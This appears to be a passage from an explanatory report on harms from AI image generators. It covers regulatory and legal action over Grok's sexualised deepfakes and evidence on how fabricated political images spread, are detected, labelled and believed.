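Removing images afterwards is a poor substitute for blocking them. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on January 15. X told the Canadian commissioner that by March 6 it had removed 126 abusive posts in response to reports from users in Canada. That number can't be compared directly with the worldwide estimates, but it is very small for a country where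 X says it has 8.8 million daily users.

### Regulators and courts

Musk said on January 3 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. The companies similarly told the Canadian commissioner that users bear the main responsibility because they decide what to request.

The commissioner rejected this in June. X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, so they needed valid consent from the people whose images it used, but they had no process for obtaining it. The companies argued that artistic and personal uses were exempt, but the commissioner found that both had broken Canada's privacy law. The difficulty of checking consent on a large social network was no excuse, since the companies had created that difficulty themselves.

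The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits. The office's news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), explains that the commissioner couldn't force them to do more because Canadian law doesn't give the office the power to issue orders.

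Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12 and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. Ofcom then announced that its researchers would audit Grok on X by testing it from their own accounts.

On October 14, Ofcom dropped its examination of children's access to pornography, at least for now, after X fixed a weakness in its age checks, according to the regulator's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom is now concentrating on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. It had not issued a provisional decision by that date.

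Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO (2026), opened formal investigations of X and xAI on February 3 over their use of personal data in Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X two weeks later on behalf of people across the EU.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In January, the Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, even though it was built into the platform, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still undecided in early December.

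The EU's ban on undressing tools also took effect that week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should just enforce the ones it has. The question is fair for the pictures on X, but AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act didn't cover Grok's own app and website. Strict enforcement against X alone could push people towards those. The new ban applies to the tools themselves, so it could help close that gap.

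Other governments acted faster. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, before X announced its broader restrictions, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14.

Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states over Grok's sexual deepfakes on November 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Women depicted in Grok's pictures have brought a proposed class action in California, where a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive output to train it further (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). The courts haven't established whether that is true.

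Virginia and Oregon both accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. A company could avoid that charge by promising less. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Oregon also argues more broadly that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court accepts this argument, a company could be liable under ordinary consumer law for releasing an image tool with weak filters, whatever it had told its users.

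## Fabricated scenes of public figures and events, and who believes them

Image services can clearly make convincing pictures of real people or places in events that never happened. It is less clear how many people see these fabricated scenes, how many viewers believe them, and whether a picture does more damage than the same lie in writing.

### Fakes that people shared in 2025 and 2026

In early 2026, the US Justice Department released more than three million documents, photos and videos from its investigation of Jeffrey Epstein, and fake additions soon followed. One picture purported to show Zohran Mamdani, by then mayor of New York, as a child with his mother, the film director Mira Nair, beside Epstein, Bill Clinton and Bill Gates. Fake pictures of Epstein with Mamdani and Nair drew millions of views on X, according to AFP. Fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in them, which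 identifies the company whose tool made them but not the person who used it.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes another Epstein fake, which supposedly showed him alive in Israel. One version on X got more than 6 million views.

A false celebrity post can need only a small edit to a real photo. On the day of the 2026 midterm elections, X users shared a photo that the Canadian singer Tate McRae had supposedly posted of herself in a red "Make America Great Again" cap. Lead Stories' *Tate McRae Did NOT Post 'Make America Great Again' Photo* (2026) found the original, in which the cap had a sportswear logo. Three detection tools classified the shared version as edited with AI but didn't identify the service used.

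On July 30, 2026, Google announced that Google Earth users could generate imagined landscapes on top of real satellite images. It withdrew the feature a day later, saying that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world" and that some had shared screenshots that seemed to break its rules (Schenck, 2026, *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*). It is unclear how many people saw those screenshots.

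The best-known example was a demonstration by Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, who used the feature to add a nuclear reactor that doesn't exist (Combs, 2026, *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*). Experts also warned that such pictures would complicate fact-checking (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash*). Investigators often use satellite pictures to check where and when other photos were taken, so a fake one could mislead them.

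The drop-box photo has a real counterpart too. In June 2026, amid unsubstantiated claims that California's primary election was rigged, people shared an AI-generated picture of a blue-haired person holding several folded papers in front of a ballot box. Tuquero (2026) found it on X, TikTok, Facebook and Threads, as reported in *This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated*. The accusation came from the text of the posts, one of which placed the scene in Glendale.

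Google's Gemini made the picture, and its logo was still visible in the bottom right corner. The letters on the ballot box were also warped. People shared the picture as evidence of fraud anyway, so at least some of them either didn't notice the logo or didn't care.

After Democrats won widely in the November midterms, a Facebook collage purported to show the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower lit in blue to celebrate. The person who posted it wrote that the celebrations remained "unverified" but still explained what they meant for democracy. Five detection tools found signs of AI in the collage, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Images Of Colosseum And Eiffel Tower Lit Blue For Democratic Wins* (2026). The collage also included Niagara Falls, and some of the pictures of blue falls that circulated that week may have been real, but the lighting had nothing to do with the election.

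Old fakes can also return with new captions. Full Fact's *Fake images of Donald Trump being carried after US midterm elections* (2026) explains that a picture of Trump being carried out of the White House, supposedly after fainting at the midterm results, seems to have come from an AI video that people had shared months earlier. No filter could have stopped the election rumour when the video was generated, because the election hadn't happened yet.

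### How common AI pictures are among false claims

A list of famous fakes can't show how common fakes are, and neither can a count of false claims like NewsGuard's, because many false claims spread without an AI picture.

One of the biggest rumours of election day needed no AI image because it started with a real fault. A programming error stopped ballot scanners across Westchester County, New York, from accepting paper ballots, and AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) describes people presenting this as proof that Democrats were cheating. The local Republican congressman, whose own seat was at stake, said there were no "shenanigans".

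Before the 2024 US elections, the researcher Valerie Wirtschafter looked at posts that X users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections. AI-generated media accounted for only 1% of the flagged posts made since ChatGPT's launch, according to GovTech's *How the Election Misinformation Landscape Is Shifting*. ChatGPT and Gemini have since added native image generation, so the share today could be much higher.

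In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) measured the share of all election images that were made by AI. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of Canada's April 2025 election, and a detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. The share was 7.9% on X and 2.2% on Bluesky.

The detector makes mistakes, which the researchers measured on a separate set of pictures from the same platforms. It caught 77.9% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of AI images, $\pi$, would satisfy

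$$0.779\,\pi + 0.008\,(1-\pi) = 0.059$$

which gives $\pi \approx 0.066$, or 6.6%. The researchers are therefore right that their overall figure is probably a little low. But the same calculation lowers the Bluesky figure to about 1.8%, and more than a third of the images flagged there would be real. The correction is rough, because the 0.8% represents only about eight mistakes on 1,057 real pictures.

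AI images made up 7.9% of the pictures on X but received only 0.5% of the views, so the average post with an AI image got about 6% as many views as the average post with a real one. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had few followers, which probably explains much of this difference.

About half of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics. Politically harmful ones received 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabricated scenes were fairly rare but drew more views than most other kinds of political AI image, such as those that openly mocked or attacked someone, possibly because people pay more attention to pictures that look like news.

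Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied a smaller set of cases in more depth, examining 112 fact checks involving possible AI content that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Still images made up 41% of the items, and videos the rest. Twenty-two items had at least a million views. The most viewed, with more than 11 million, was a picture of fictional characters at a protest in Turkey, so a high view count doesn't necessarily mean many people were fooled.

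The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 items had a real potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as unrest, abuse or financial loss. The other 66 had little or none, mostly because too few people believed the claim (24 items), the subject was inconsequential (19) or the claim was only slightly inaccurate (17). More than half of the items with at least a million views were in this low-risk group, including fake pictures of the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak in a hospital bed.

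Another low-risk item was a fake photo of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, being led off a plane. It closely resembles the arrest picture, except that American forces really had seized Maduro. Details such as his clothes were false, but the photo gave viewers a roughly correct idea of what had happened.

These are judgements about potential harm, and the researchers didn't measure whether harm occurred. Full Fact also chooses claims that seem worth checking, so its cases aren't a random sample. It was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, and "almost certain" in 13 more.

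The sample probably leaves out some of the best fakes, because visible or audible glitches were the most common evidence of AI (68 cases), and a picture without glitches is harder to catch. The sample may also make Google look worse than other companies. Watermarks identified a particular tool in 28 cases, 18 of them Google's, but fact-checkers could detect 13 of those 18 only through SynthID. If another company's tool left no durable mark, its pictures would often have been counted as having an unknown maker.

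### Whether people can recognise an AI photo

In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 participants each classified 20 portraits as real or AI-generated. The fakes came from ChatGPT's 2025 image model and Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which seems to reanalyse the same data, gives an accuracy of 88.9% for Imagen 3 pictures and 80.4% for ChatGPT's. About two-thirds of participants reported looking for a painting-like quality. If pictures from newer models lack that quality, people may now do worse.

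In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) found an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people who judged pictures from a set of 120 difficult cases, with fakes made in Midjourney. Pavão deliberately chose fakes that were hard to spot, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results. The first experiment is a better guide to how well people spot an average AI portrait, while Pavão's is closer to how they would do against a careful forger, who can make 50 pictures and post only the best one.

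*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large 2024 study in several countries, in which people judging images, audio and text often did no better than chance.

Even 85% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because most pictures that people come across are real. Participants in the larger experiment wrongly called 14.3% of real photos fake and correctly identified 84.7% of the AI ones. Suppose that they were equally accurate on a feed in which 6.6% of images came from AI, the corrected estimate for Canada. The share of their "fake" verdicts that would be correct is

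$$\frac{0.066 \times 0.847}{0.066 \times 0.847 + 0.934 \times 0.143} \approx 0.30$$

So about 70% of the pictures they dismissed would be real. Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything may avoid a few hoaxes but also reject a lot of good evidence.

This evidence concerns only how a picture looks, and the two recent experiments used portraits. A viewer who sees a picture of a politician's arrest can also check whether any news organisation has reported it. Full Fact relied on a lack of supporting evidence in 60 of its 112 cases. But participants in these experiments knew they were looking for fakes, while someone scrolling through a feed may never wonder whether a picture is real.

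### Whether a picture persuades better than words

A fake video can lower people's opinion of a politician. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Dobber and colleagues, in which 278 Dutch participants saw either a genuine video of a Christian Democratic politician or a version altered to make him seem to joke about the crucifixion. People who saw the fake liked him less, but their opinion of his party didn't change much.

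That experiment compared a fake with a harmless video, so it doesn't show whether the same lie would have been as convincing in writing. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*. They showed invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren to a sample drawn from about 5,750 Americans, as a deepfake video, an audio recording or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed the scandal had happened, but the video was no more convincing than the audio or the text.

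Both experiments used video technology from around 2020, so the fakes may not have been good enough. Experiments with genuine footage can help address this, because a perfect fake would look exactly like a real video. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues gave 7,609 Americans political messages either as real videos or as written versions of them. The videos made people somewhat more likely than the text did to believe that the speaker had really said those things, but had only a slightly larger effect on their attitudes.

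This suggests that better realism would make fakes more believable without making them much more persuasive. But most of the videos in that experiment were advertisements or clips of people talking about an issue. A photo of a senator in handcuffs is different, and might be more persuasive than a sentence saying police had arrested the senator.

Participants in experiments like these also have to look at what they are shown, whereas people skip most posts on a real feed. There, a striking picture may get people to notice a false claim they would otherwise have skipped. If so, the picture's main advantage is that more people see the claim. The Canadian data fit this idea, since realistic fabricated scenes drew more views than most political AI images, but Livernoche and colleagues didn't compare them with the same claims in text.

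### What labels change

Labels can make people less likely to believe a false post, but they also affect how people judge the content around it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people in the US and EU judged true and false news posts illustrated with either human-made or AI-generated images. Some participants saw labels on the AI images.

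The participants treated the labels as a guide to whether a post was true. They became more likely to believe false posts with human-made pictures, which had no label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which appears to summarise the same experiment, adds that people were less likely to believe false claims with labelled AI images, but also more sceptical of true ones.

A label shows who or what made a picture, but viewers want to know whether the claim that comes with it is true, and the label is often a poor guide to that. A label on the Maduro picture would have been correct, even though he really was in custody. A genuine photo of Westchester's broken scanners would have had no label, even in a post about cheating that never happened.

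The side effect could outweigh the benefit, because AI images accompany only a minority of false claims. Suppose someone sees 1,000 misleading posts, 60 of them with labelled AI images. If the labels make the person 20 percentage points less likely to believe each of those 60, they prevent 12 false beliefs. But if the absence of a label makes the person 2 points more likely to believe each of the other 940, that adds about 19 false beliefs. These percentages are invented for illustration.

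Other experiments have found similar side effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which warnings on some items made the others seem more credible, even after researchers had explained how the warnings worked. It also describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it, but only if they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, similar to the mixture of content in social media feeds.

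People also mistrust correct labels. In the 2025 label experiment, 67.3% of participants who had seen only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images. Nearly half thought some human-made pictures had been wrongly labelled.

Disclosure may also harm honest users. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost some of their audience's trust, whether or not the disclosure was compulsory. A charity that labels an illustration may therefore look less trustworthy, and hoaxers will try to avoid the label.

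A label's wording can make it more effective. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, labels that only said AI was involved had little effect on whether people meant to engage with a post. Labels that warned of possible harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But someone has to decide that a post is harmful before adding such a label, and a watermark can't automate that decision.

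Invisible provenance marks avoid many of these side effects because most viewers never see them. They mainly help fact-checkers, for whom SynthID was much stronger evidence that the Mamdani pictures were AI-generated than warped lettering could have been.

### Calling real evidence fake

If people know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught in a real scandal can claim that the evidence is fake. Researchers call the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that a photo of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-made.

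Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured how well politicians can protect their support by calling true stories misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then received an invented response from the politician involved. Claiming that the story was misinformation raised support for the politician, even among people from the other party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing.

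But the denial worked only when people had read about the scandal, and mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. The false claims didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

These experiments predate the current image generators, and their age matters a lot here. Denying a video may have failed because viewers assumed that a fake of that quality was impossible. As people learn otherwise, politicians may find it easier to dismiss genuine recordings. The effect for photos is less clear, because the researchers tested only text and video. Anyone can now fake a still picture in a minute, so politicians may already be able to deny a photo as easily as a written report.

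### How much political fakes matter

Researchers who think people exaggerate the danger often start with the 2024 elections, for which many experts had predicted a flood of deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They also argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

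People still share simple fakes. After the 2026 midterms, they shared a screenshot of a post in which Trump supposedly told voters, "you are an enemy of the greatest president to ever live". Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post 'Enemy Of The Greatest President' Message* (2026) found no such post on his account or in an archive of his posts. Someone may have used AI to make the screenshot, but a basic photo editor would have been enough.

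The sceptics also argue that political fakes mostly reach people who already agree with them. The blue Colosseum pleased Democrats, and the California ballot box picture appealed to people who already suspected fraud. Neither is likely to have changed many votes. But a fake can also strengthen existing beliefs or give people a reason to act on them. Someone who believes they have seen fraud may treat election workers very differently from someone who vaguely suspects it.

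The 2026 midterms seem to offer a larger test. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

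*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) states its conclusion in its title. Talarico's win is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI ads are irresistible, but he might have won by more without them, and a national swing against Republicans could have hidden a modest effect. The ads are also a poor guide to the effect of anonymous hoaxes, because viewers expect attack ads to be one-sided, and *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) identifies a conservative non-profit as the source of several.

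The argument that the danger is underestimated is stronger for small targets than for national elections. In October 2025, someone posted an AI video of the British MP George Freeman announcing that he was leaving the Conservatives for Reform UK. It got only about 2,000 views, according to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, but the media discussed it and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. The video probably mattered to Freeman despite its small audience.

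A fake may also need to fool only one person to do harm, a risk that averages across millions of viewers can't capture. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a news report that an African leader contacted France's president, Emmanuel Macron, after seeing an AI video about a coup in France that hadn't happened.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data in which election officials name damage to public trust as one of their main concerns about AI-generated content. Local officials have particular reason to worry. Reporters can check a fake photo of Trump fainting within hours, but a fake photo of a county clerk destroying ballots might circulate for days in a place with no local newspaper. The clerk may also face threats from people whose votes the photo would never have changed.

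Better realism is harder to assess, because almost all of the evidence is older than the current image models.

| Finding | Age of the material | Likely effect of better images |
|---|---|---|
| AI media were 1% of posts flagged on X | Before the 2024 elections | The share has probably risen |
| AI images got 0.5% of views on X (Livernoche and colleagues) | April 2025 | Uncertain, since reach also depends on who posts them |
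| People recognised 85% of portraits correctly (*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*) | Models from July 2025 | Accuracy has probably fallen |
| Fake video was no more convincing than text | About 2020 | The gap may have grown a little |
| Missing labels made false posts more believable (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*) | 2025 or earlier | Little change |
| Denials worked against text but not video | Before 2024 | Denials of video may work better now |

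The two sides are mostly discussing different harms, so they disagree less than they appear to. The counts and the experiments make it unlikely that fabricated pictures have swung a national election. They are much weaker evidence against serious harm to a particular person or to trust in a county's election office, because studies of average views and average opinions would hardly detect either.

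Image services' safeguards for real people are also weakest in such local cases, because a filter is much less likely to recognise a county clerk than a president.
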